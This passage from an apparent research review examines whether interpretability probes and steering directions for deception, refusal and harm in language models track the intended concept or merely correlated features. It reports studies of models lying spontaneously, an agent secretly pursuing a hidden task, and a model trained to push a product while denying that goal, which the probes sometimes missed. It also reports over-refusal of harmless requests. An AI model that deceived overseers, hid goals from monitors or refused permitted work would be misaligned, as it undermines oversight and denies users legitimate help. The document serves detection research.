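In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must emphasize safety, even if this means leaving things out. When an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes, the model answers truthfully. The baseline probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the baseline probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. This fits von Klinski and colleagues' finding that such probes fail to distinguish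 honesty from obedience.

### When two properties always agree

Jayabahu studied this kind of confusion in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally that number and tell a rival the other one. The table shows the number the model should give in each case.

| | Secret number is 0 | Secret number is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | 0 | 1 |
| A rival asks | 1 | 0 |

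Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the secret number using only examples from the top row, where the model is supposed to be honest. In all of these examples, the secret number is the same as the required answer, so training a probe for one is the same calculation as training it for the other. Even if the probe scores perfectly on new examples from the top row, we can't tell which one it reads. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

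The two readings make opposite predictions in the bottom row. An AUC compares examples labelled 1 with examples labelled 0, and swapping the labels reverses every comparison, so for rivals

AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the secret number

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. When a rival asked, probes trained only on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the secret number, but they scored 0.994 for the required answer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the secret number on the same activations, so the ally-only probes' low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

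A probe trained on allies does not always follow the required answer. In a Llama model that gave every rival the same answer, such a probe still had an AUC of 0.815 for the secret number. The training labels alone do not determine whether a probe will follow the secret number or the required answer. Two probes for another Llama model both had 100% accuracy on allies under the same prompt, but their AUCs on rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. One had been trained on that prompt and the other on a different one.

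Jayabahu makes five recommendations:

1. Train truth probes on both honest and deceptive situations when labelled examples exist. Without them, don't take a score below chance as proof that the model has lost the truth.
2. When comparing prompts or models, report the results of one fixed probe as well as those of probes retrained for each case.
3. Vary which symbol stands for which answer, so that the probe can't simply read the next letter or digit.
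4. Report how often the model lies separately for each true answer, and compare ways of inducing deception only between models that behave alike. A model that tells every rival "1" is wrong half the time without responding to the secret number at all.
5. Choose token positions that correspond across models' chat formats, and report the uncertainty of every score.

Jayabahu acknowledges that the first recommendation is hard to follow for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. The experiment is also limited because the probes trained on both rows had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the secret number, so the probes may be reading a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. The probe did no better than chance up to layer 16, and then its score rose to 1.000, whereas a stated number was readable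 by layer 4. This suggests that the probe can read more than a stored copy, but none of the models in that version deceived reliably.

### Lies with and without instructions

A deployed model that deceives its users will usually do so without an instruction to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception with and without such an instruction in Llama 3.1 70B. For instructed deception, the prompt told the model to make something up or leave something out. For spontaneous deception, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the reply was deceptive.

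Luikham found a direction for each case by subtracting the average activations for honest replies from those for deceptive ones. The cosine similarity between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Unrelated directions in this space would have a similarity of about 0.01, so the instructed and spontaneous directions are related. But even at 0.52, the angle between them is nearly 60°.

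Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round:

| Training examples | Test examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The last result is still good, but it doesn't show how poorly probes can classify spontaneous deception. Luikham trained probes on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. The probes recognized 99.5% of honest replies but correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A developer who tested such a probe only on instructed lies would not discover this weakness, because the probe classified those perfectly.

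#### Detection and control come apart

Steering gave a different pattern. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to spontaneous prompts raised the judge's average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to only 46. The instructed directions generally worked better, but for omission the spontaneous direction had the larger effect.

The best place to detect deception was also different from the best place to control it. Luikham's most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reply. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUC of only 0.60 at that token, and probes worked much better on the reply.

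Similarly, Jayabahu found that in a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the direction that best revealed the secret number influenced the answers less than the ally-trained direction did. When the secret number was 1, steering with the direction that best revealed it moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while steering with the ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%.

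This makes steering experiments on SAE features harder to interpret. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it had a reason to lie about its role. It kept lying even when the researchers turned features with deception-related labels down to their minimum, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The paper suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that the features may not capture the mechanism behind the lies. Another possibility is that some of the features respond to deception without causing it. The result is therefore strong evidence against using these features to prevent lying, but weaker evidence against using them to detect it.

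SAE features do not seem to make deception much easier to detect either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes trained on the full activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes trained on its SAE features. The SAE probes generally did about as well or slightly worse. The main exception was a test in which the model was under pressure to avoid a harmful answer, where SAE features improved some scores.

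### When a correlate is good enough

A probe that responds to something that accompanies deception can still be a useful alarm, as long as the two occur together where people use the probe. Suppose a probe flags 90% of lies, 90% of role-play and 1% of everything else, and that one reply in 1,000 is a lie. If 5% of the replies in a chat service are role-play, fewer than 2% of the alarms will be lies. In a coding tool where only one reply in 10,000 is role-play, about 8% of the alarms will be lies. A team that can review a dozen alarms for every lie it finds may be satisfied with the probe in the coding tool.

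More varied training examples can also make the correlate more reliable. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained statements the model should know were false. In many transcripts, the model first answers a question and then says whether its answer was accurate. The researchers included all four combinations of honest and dishonest replies, so an earlier lie did not reveal whether the final reply was also a lie.

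These probes worked well on AI agents secretly pursuing a second task, and often did better than language models that monitored the agents' actions. The researchers asked each agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, and filled in the answer "No" for it. This turned hidden misbehaviour into a false statement that the probe could detect. Steps that an agent took before starting its secret task counted as innocent, even though the instruction to pursue the task was already in its prompt. A probe that recognized only the instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps.

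Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives could be a problem in real use. A probe that doesn't fire is also weak evidence of honesty, because it may miss deception that lacks the usual accompaniments or depends on the situation. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. The model behaved normally with free users. The probe caught nearly all the false denials to business customers, but almost none of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. A safety team that questioned the model only as free users would probably have found nothing wrong.

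## Do refusal and danger features separate harm from alarming words?

Refusals are much easier to detect than lies, but harmful requests, alarming words and refusals tend to occur together. A unit labelled "danger" or "refusal" could respond to any of them. They can also occur separately, as when a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, a harmless request that contains an alarming word. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request *over-refusal*.

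### What goes into a refusal direction

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by taking a *difference in means*:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on everyday instructions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

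The harmful and everyday prompts differ in much more than whether the model refuses them. The harmful prompts ask for dangerous things, on topics such as weapons and fraud, and they also differ in tone and vocabulary. Many are blunt one-line questions, while the everyday prompts include requests to summarize a text or plan a meal.

Suppose each of these properties adds its own fixed vector to the model's activations. The difference in means is then

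r = Δ₁v₁ + Δ₂v₂ + Δ₃v₃ + …

where each v is the vector for one property and each Δ is the share of harmful prompts with that property minus the share of everyday instructions with it. If every prompt in the harmful set is harmful, 90% contain alarming words and the model refuses 95%, while the figures for everyday instructions are 0, 5% and 0, then the weights are 1 for harm, 0.85 for wording and 0.95 for refusal. Real activations don't add up this neatly, but the calculation has no way to pick out refusal from the other differences.

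Using a different pair of prompt sets changes the weights. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average for harmful prompts that the model answers from the average for harmful prompts that it refuses. All the prompts are harmful, so the weight on harm should be close to zero. Wording may still contribute. If 95% of the refused prompts and 70% of the answered ones contain alarming words, the weight on alarming words is 0.25.

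Kwon and colleagues also compared three signals for deciding when to steer Llama 3.1. One used a fixed threshold at a single layer and fired on many ordinary mathematics problems. Another compared each prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples and missed many harmful prompts. Their own signal, which measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction across all layers, separated harmful from harmless prompts more consistently. This comparison provides little evidence about the contrast within the harmful set, because the signals also used different layers and thresholds, and the harmless examples were everyday instructions.

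### Refusals that have nothing to do with danger

Models also refuse questions that they can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals, using sets of four similarly worded prompts on the same topic. One set might ask for the phone numbers of a fictional person, a private individual and, as controls, two organizations that publish theirs. After automatic checks, they had 269 sets on 20 topics. They kept the 213 for which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered both controls.

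For each kind of refusal, subtracting the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts gave a direction. At the layer where the safety and knowledge directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Probes trained on the safety prompts and their controls were 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts and their controls. Probes trained on the knowledge set were only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety set, where guessing would give 50%.

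A probe that learned only from safety refusals also responds to questions about people who don't exist. Son and colleagues checked which words the directions made more likely. The shared part made "sorry" and "regret" more likely, while the difference between the directions separated words such as "legal" and "privacy" from words such as "Based" and "presently". This suggests that the shared part has more to do with declining than with danger. But a request for a fictional person's number may still look like a breach of privacy. And because the researchers kept only prompts that the models refused, harm and refusal always occur together in the safety pairs, as the secret number and the required answer do in Jayabahu's game.

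In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) removed danger from the contrast by asking three models harmless questions that the accompanying picture couldn't answer. They then compared each model's activations on the questions it refused with its activations on those it answered anyway. Adding the resulting direction raised refusal in all 21 combinations of model and instructions, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. In the conditions they analysed most closely, at most 1.1% of answers turned into refusals on safety grounds. It is fair to call this a "refusal direction", but a developer could not use it to detect dangerous requests.

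#### Eleven directions and two clusters

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two concerned things a model can't do, two contained prompts too vague or incomplete to answer, and one contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly unrelated. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for inability and missing information.

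Ten of the 11 directions subtract an average from the same pool of benign prompts, which could raise the similarities between them. If the averages for two refusal categories and the benign pool were three equally distant points, the lines from the benign point to the other two would meet at 60°, giving a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two categories could therefore have a similarity of about 0.5 with nothing in common except their distance from the benign pool. The shared pool doesn't explain why some pairs are more similar than others, so the clusters are better evidence than the typical value. Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79 is also harder to explain this way, since they used separate controls for each direction. Even if the two control averages had been identical, the same geometry would produce a similarity of only 0.5.

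Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations while it responded to 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The unsteered model had refused half of each. Steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Two other models mostly behaved the same way, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on them. The share of prompts handled correctly started at 50% and stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% across all three models and all 11 directions.

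The directions changed how the models refused. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. But none of them made the models better at choosing which prompts to refuse. The directions could still be good detectors of harm, because steering adds the same amount to every prompt. It would raise refusal of benign prompts even if a direction's activity without steering tracked harm perfectly.

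### A test with four cells

To find out whether a danger feature responds to harm or to alarming words, researchers need harmful prompts without such words and harmless prompts that contain them. The table shows an invented feature's response to four kinds of request.

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "How do I steal my grandmother's savings?" Active | "Write my grandmother a friendly note asking for her bank PIN." Inactive |
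| Benign | "How do I kill the weeds in my drive?" Active | "How do I bake bread?" Inactive |

Most harmful prompts in a typical test resemble the one at the top left, and most everyday instructions resemble the one at the bottom right. The feature's AUC is 1 on those two cells and 0 on the other two, because it is active on the harmless prompt about weeds and inactive on the harmful note to the grandmother. With equal numbers of prompts in all four cells, the AUC is 0.5, which is chance. If alarming words appear in 95% of the harmful prompts in a collection and 5% of the benign ones, the AUC is 0.95, even though the feature responds only to wording.

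With all four cells, we can separate the two effects. Write HA for the average response to harmful requests in alarming words, BP for benign requests in plain words, and so on. Then

effect of harm = [(HA − BA) + (HP − BP)] / 2

effect of wording = [(HA − HP) + (BA − BP)] / 2

The harm and wording effects add up to HA − BP, the difference between the two cells researchers usually test, so the usual test can't separate them. If we count an active feature as 1 and an inactive one as 0, the invented feature has a harm effect of 0 and a wording effect of 1.

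A measured version of this table is more encouraging. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports average harm-probe scores in a small Qwen model of 0.98 for harmful prompts with either alarming or plain wording, 0.23 for benign prompts with alarming words, and 0.04 for plain benign prompts. Harm therefore raises the score by about 0.85 on average and alarming wording by about 0.10, so a probe can separate the two fairly well.

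#### Bombs and bread

Many danger probes do much worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from everyday ones in several versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. The researchers then had a language model make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious.

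The word "bomb" can't explain this result, because the prompts no longer contained it. When Wang and colleagues rephrased the harmless prompts as well, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100% on the two collections they report, so the probes had evidently learned how malicious prompts tend to be phrased. They had also learned alarming words, since 40 to 80% of results were false positives on safe prompts such as one about killing a Python process. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on the original task, so a high score on that task doesn't require any information about harm.

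Phrasing is a third property, and testing every combination of harm, wording and phrasing would take eight cells. A researcher who tested only the four combinations of harm and wording, using short "How to" questions throughout, would have missed this problem.

#### How wording affects refusal

Alarming words also affect whether models refuse. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took benign prompts that models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that their method had identified as unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points.

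The researchers also added unrelated words to the end of 20 benign prompts that one model had almost never refused. The ten words with the strongest predicted effect raised refusal by 37 points more than neutral words of the same length. However, in 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so it may have been reacting to a change in what the request seemed to be about, not to wording alone. Synonyms are better evidence for an effect of wording because they leave the request unchanged.

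### Harm and refusal inside the model

A model might refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful, or even though it represents the request as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for this difference at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the instruction.

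*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmless requests the model refused had activations like those of other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but more like those of refused harmful requests at the end of the prompt. The activity therefore seems to follow harm at the first position and refusal at the second, so a probe's label would depend on which token it reads. The paper also reports that harm directions vary by type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A danger probe trained on requests about weapons may therefore work less well on fraud than the consistency of refusal directions would suggest.

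The measured similarity between a model's harm and refusal directions depends heavily on where and how researchers calculate them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later point. When both were calculated at the end of the instruction, the similarity was 0.977, a result Reblitz-Richardson calls "close to tautological" because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. In the model's written reasoning, the similarity was 0.49. A developer who saw only one of these figures could conclude that the two directions are nearly independent, moderately related or almost identical.

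Similarity was also low in a model other than GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer.

### Does steering settle the label?

Most of this evidence is correlational, linking prompts to activity. Steering can add causal evidence, because a direction's label implies what adding that direction should do. Adding a harm direction should make a model judge harmless requests to be harmful, while adding a refusal direction should make it refuse without changing its judgement.

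Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good support for giving the two directions different labels, because the labels implied different results and the experiment could have contradicted them.

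#### The list of outcomes

The label a direction gets also depends on what researchers measure. Either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so if Zhao and colleagues had counted only refusals, they could have labelled both directions "refusal" or both "harm".

Other directions would have passed that test. Zhang and colleagues calculated a direction from the difference in activations between prompts that differed only in their final word, which was either alarming, such as "bomb", or neutral, such as "garden". Steering along this direction raised refusal in all eight models by 4 to 39 points. Joad and colleagues' direction for incomplete requests also made models refuse. An increase in refusal is therefore compatible with labeling a direction "harm", "alarming words", "missing information" or "refusal".

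A list of outcomes can also be too short to distinguish a preference for harm from a tendency to mention the harmful option. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), a steered model chose between a button that would delete a user's poems and photos of their children and one that would delete the user's spam folder. It chose to delete the poems and photos 94% of the time, and never did so without steering. The researchers also asked which button was better and which was worse. On 52% of prompts, a steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions, so they don't interpret its choices as an explicit preference for harm. Steering may have made the model more likely to mention that button, a possibility they would have missed if they had asked only which button was better.

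Zhao and colleagues' question has a similar weakness, because a direction that made the model say "Certainly" to everything would look like a harm direction. Asking whether the request is *safe*, with the same two answers, would help to rule this out, since a harm direction should then make "No" more likely.

#### Random directions

Strong steering in almost any direction can disturb a model, so researchers also need to test a random direction of the same length. In The Pain Axis, random steering led the model to delete the poems and photos 19% of the time. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, but the right baseline for it is this 19% rather than the 0% seen without steering.

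This control changed the conclusion for one of Reblitz-Richardson's results. In the first test, adding a harm direction to Llama 3.1 8B reversed 23% of its judgements about whether a request was harmful. In a new test that included random directions of the same length, the harm direction reversed none of them and moved the answers slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on a larger Qwen model, where steering had reversed 33% of judgements.

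Suresh and colleagues' direction for unanswerable picture questions did pass this kind of test, raising refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than a random direction or one calculated after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels. But they used only one random and one shuffled direction per model, in two of the seven instruction conditions, so we don't know how much the effects of other random directions would vary. They also caution that the result shows the direction can influence refusal but doesn't establish that the model normally uses it to judge whether a picture contains the answer.

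Steering with random directions can rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect as a refusal direction. But it is a weak test of the refusal label, as recipes are for a deception feature, because few random directions have anything to do with refusal. Directions for alarming words or incomplete requests are a stronger test. In Joad and colleagues' experiment, random SAE features had much weaker effects than the refusal features, but directions from very different kinds of refusal had almost the same effect as one another.

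#### Dormant pathways

*Activation patching* is a more controlled intervention than steering. Researchers run a model on one input, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another input. To patch a single direction v, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along it. If a and b are the activations on the two inputs and v has length 1, the second becomes

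b + (a·v − b·v)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that intervening on a direction can change a model's output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the information being tested.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first depends on the input, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on both inputs we compare, whose activations are a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). We patch b to match a along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Since a·v − b·v = √2, b becomes (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes, although this number never carried any information about the input. The patch has activated a normally dormant pathway. Patching both numbers would turn b into (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

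Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the next word should be "Mary". They used an optimization method to find a direction in one layer's neurons that seemed to record which name came first. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. When they patched all of the layer's neurons, the preference grew by 8%, which would be very odd if those neurons normally supplied the information.

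The same method also found a direction that passed these checks. It was in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer adds its output to and later layers read from. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 141%, so the model now tended to favour the wrong name. The reduction was still 128% without the part of the direction that the relevant later components can't read, and 124% when the researchers patched the whole residual stream at that point. They recommend looking for directions in places like this, which all the relevant information has to pass through, and checking how the model produces and reads a direction as well as how the direction affects the output.

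Refusal directions usually come from the residual stream, so this illusion is less of a threat to them. But the earlier concern about steering activity beyond its normal range still applies. Joad and colleagues, for example, generally looked for a steering strength that produced refusal on at least 90% of harmful prompts.

Patching can also help show what a model's refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and patched activity from one request into the other. The patches covered a growing number of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. With 16 directions, they reproduced 66% of a full patch's effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Patches along random directions had almost no effect. A single harm direction affected refusal about as much as the 16 moral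 ones, which suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm more than on moral content in general. The evidence is thin, because the confidence interval for a related difference between judgement and refusal included zero. In Llama 3.1, a similar test gave 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so the same description may not fit refusal in both models.

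## Is there a right list of alternatives to test?

Suppose we test the invented deception unit on 1,000 texts, and it is active on all the deceptive ones and no others. The label "deception" fits these results, but so does "deception, or any recipe that contains both saffron and the word Tuesday", as long as no recipe in the test contained both. If we then tested such a recipe and the unit was inactive, that would rule out the second label, but the same label with "Wednesday" would still fit. We can put each untested text inside or outside the concept without contradicting any result, so if k texts remain untested, 2ᵏ concepts fit the data. For 20 untested texts, that is more than a million concepts.

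Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. It rarely bothers scientists, because they can use background knowledge to rule out most of the rivals. For example, we know of no reason why training would produce a saffron unit. But this knowledge is less reliable for artificial networks. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Before anyone found it, the label "cat face or car front" would have seemed almost as implausible as the one about saffron.

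Some alternatives to a unit's label cannot be ruled out by any test. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles whenever it has three sides, so no picture could show whether a triangle detector responds to the angles or the sides. This does no harm to anyone who uses the detector, because both labels apply to exactly the same figures. The alternatives to worry about match the label on every input in the test but differ from it on later inputs.

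### Flies, or small dark moving things?

Philosophers of mind have a similar problem with thoughts. On the simplest causal theory, a brain state represents whatever causes it. If a fox in poor light causes the same state as a dog, we want to say the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But on this theory the state represents "dog or fox", so there was no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor with making this famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*. Similarly, when the deception unit is active on a fraud report, we have to ask whether the unit's activation is an error or our label for the unit is wrong.

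The standard example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural habitat, most such things are flies. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the cell that triggers the snap represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* raises the same question about TSDNs, real neurons whose activity could represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

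One answer is that a state represents whatever causes it under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. For an artificial unit, the right alternatives would then be those that occur in ordinary, unambiguous inputs. But it is hard to choose the normal conditions without first deciding what the state represents. If a unit responds to both deception and role-play, for example, a developer will find that "deception" is a good label only if they consider role-play abnormal.

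Another answer appeals to biological function. Hearts both pump and thump, but pumping is their function because only pumping helped our ancestors survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the frog is a harder case, because its ancestors got food by detecting small, dark, moving things. "Food" and "small, dark, moving" therefore both help explain why the cell evolved. Karen Neander chooses "small, dark, moving", since the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value and so can't have evolved to respond to it.

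Language models didn't evolve, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback can also give internal states a function. On this view, the right alternatives to test would be those that made a difference during training. If the training texts hardly ever separated lying from talk about lying, there may be no fact about which of the two the unit represents. Bergman (2024) argues that such theories can accept some indeterminacy. That seems reasonable for deception units too, because there is still a fact about whether the unit will be active on the next fraud report.

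Fred Dretske's version of the theory also relies on learning, and Fodor's objection to it applies directly to probes. Suppose a student learns to recognize dogs and first sees a fox just after the lessons end. The student would have responded to the fox in the same way during the lessons, so why say that the student learned "dog" rather than "dog or fox"? The theory can't appeal to the teacher having meant "dog", because it has to explain how the teacher's thoughts get their meaning too.

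A probe is a tool, so we can appeal to its user's intentions to say what it is for. A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it to measure either. A researcher can likewise decide that a probe is for detecting deception. It is then making an error when it flags role-play, though the decision doesn't make these errors less frequent.

#### What the rest of the system does with the signal

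Ruth Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The frog's prey-catching system helps the frog only when there is food where it snaps, so on Millikan's account the cell represents "frog food". For an artificial unit, the right alternatives to test would be those that affect how later parts of the model use its activity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) considers whether Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature might simply be a "bridge" or "famous landmark" feature. If later layers used its activity in the same way for every famous landmark, "famous landmark" would be the better label.

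A story by Paul Pietroski shows why this answer may not suit a safety team. Imaginary creatures called kimu have a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators in the valley called snorf. The state evolved only because it helped kimu avoid snorf, so on Millikan's theory it represents the absence of snorf. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk over to it.

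Millikan accepts this consequence, and she may be right about what the state represents. But predicting where the kimu will go requires knowing that the state responds to red. Similarly, a safety team that wants to predict an alarm's mistakes needs to know what activates the unit, whatever the unit's activity is for.

### Deception rather than what?

None of these theories gives us a list of alternatives. One response is to make the list part of the claim. On a *contrastive* view, "this unit represents deception" is incomplete until we add "rather than recipes, weather reports or code". Yan and colleagues come close to this view when they define labelling a unit as the task of finding the most similar concept in a chosen set. "Crosswalk" and "horizontal lines" could then both be correct labels for the same AlexNet unit, each relative to a different list.

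This makes labels accurate and easy to check, but units can qualify for them very easily, as the dispute about pain showed. Such a label also gives no information about how the unit responds to texts that aren't on the list, and a monitor will process many of those.

The contrastive view also overstates how much depends on the list. Adding "horizontal lines" changed the AlexNet unit's best label but not its score for "crosswalk". So we can say how well a single label fits without mentioning any alternatives, as long as we specify the inputs.

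### Categories of the system's own

On a *realist* view, some categories belong to the system itself, and a label that names one of them will survive any fair test. Face cells offer some support for this view because they change how they encode an image when it shows a face but not when it shows another object, although the category that triggers the change isn't quite the human category of faces. Some SAE features disappear when the random seed changes, which is evidence against treating every feature as a category that belongs to the system.

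The most ambitious realist claim about AI is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They used each model's activations to measure the similarity between pairs of inputs, and found that these similarities match more closely across different models as the models get larger and better. They suggested that the models' representations are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality.

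Landau and Keren object that this kind of agreement can't show what the models represent. Two models might both place phishing emails close to fraud reports and far from recipes, whether they represent dishonesty as a topic or deception itself. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models have more opportunities to agree by chance. Correcting for this removed much of the agreement, though some more local similarities remained.

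A realist doesn't have to assume that a system's categories match ours. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 sparse autoencoders of the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. One feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The features seemed to respond to something more like "this letter near the start".

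Zhang and colleagues also looked for a rule to describe the "b" feature. Their rule scored 0.93 on tokens held back for testing but had an F1 of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary, so the usual test on held-back examples made a poor description look good. Researchers can rarely check a description against every item, but they could here because a model's vocabulary is finite.

### Concepts that people have no word for

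If a system has categories of its own, some of them may look like mixtures to us. In an example from an online discussion, a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studies a unit that tracks entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a physical system could be in. The unit becomes more active when the physical system gets warmer, so "warmth" seems a good label. But it also becomes more active when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the unit is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

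The researcher could discover the mistake without knowing the word "entropy". When ice melts at a constant temperature, the unit's activity goes up even though nothing gets warmer and no gases mix. When someone slowly compresses a gas in an insulated cylinder, the gas heats up, but its entropy stays the same and so does the unit's activity. Both results contradict "warmth or mixing" but fit a single concept, entropy.

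*Polysemanticity is a misnomer* points out that nearly any idea could in theory have its own word, so having a word for something isn't the test. We could call the Inception neuron a "catcar" detector, but the new word wouldn't help us predict how the neuron responds to a third kind of picture. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* reports that, as far as anyone can tell, the cats and cars that activate this neuron have no relevant feature in common.

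So if people can learn a concept from some of the unit's responses and use it to predict others, the unit only seems mixed because our vocabulary lacks that concept. Chess provides some evidence that people can learn concepts this way. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes how Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. If nobody can learn such a concept for the cat-and-car neuron, that is evidence that it really is mixed, but it doesn't prove it, since we may have tried the wrong examples.

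Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing words even when a familiar one seems to fit. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They accept that a long description in ordinary words might do the same job, but think it would be as awkward as talking about houses without the word "house".

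Using a new word for what a "deception" feature detects makes it harder to assume that the feature matches our idea of deception, but a safety team still won't know from the word which lies the feature will miss.

### Can the data supply the list?

Another way to avoid depending on our own vocabulary is to take the test items from the inputs a system receives. Concepts then appear in realistic proportions, but a random sample tends to miss rare ones, just as a random hundred concepts would usually miss the ones closest to Jennifer Aniston. The sample also reflects what people have asked so far, which may change.

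Researchers can also let an algorithm group the inputs by which features they activate. When Zhang and colleagues did this, they found some sensible categories they hadn't specified in advance. The tokens that activated both a feature for forms of "add" and one for sorting verbs were mostly words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Other combinations had no apparent meaning, even though their features were often active together.

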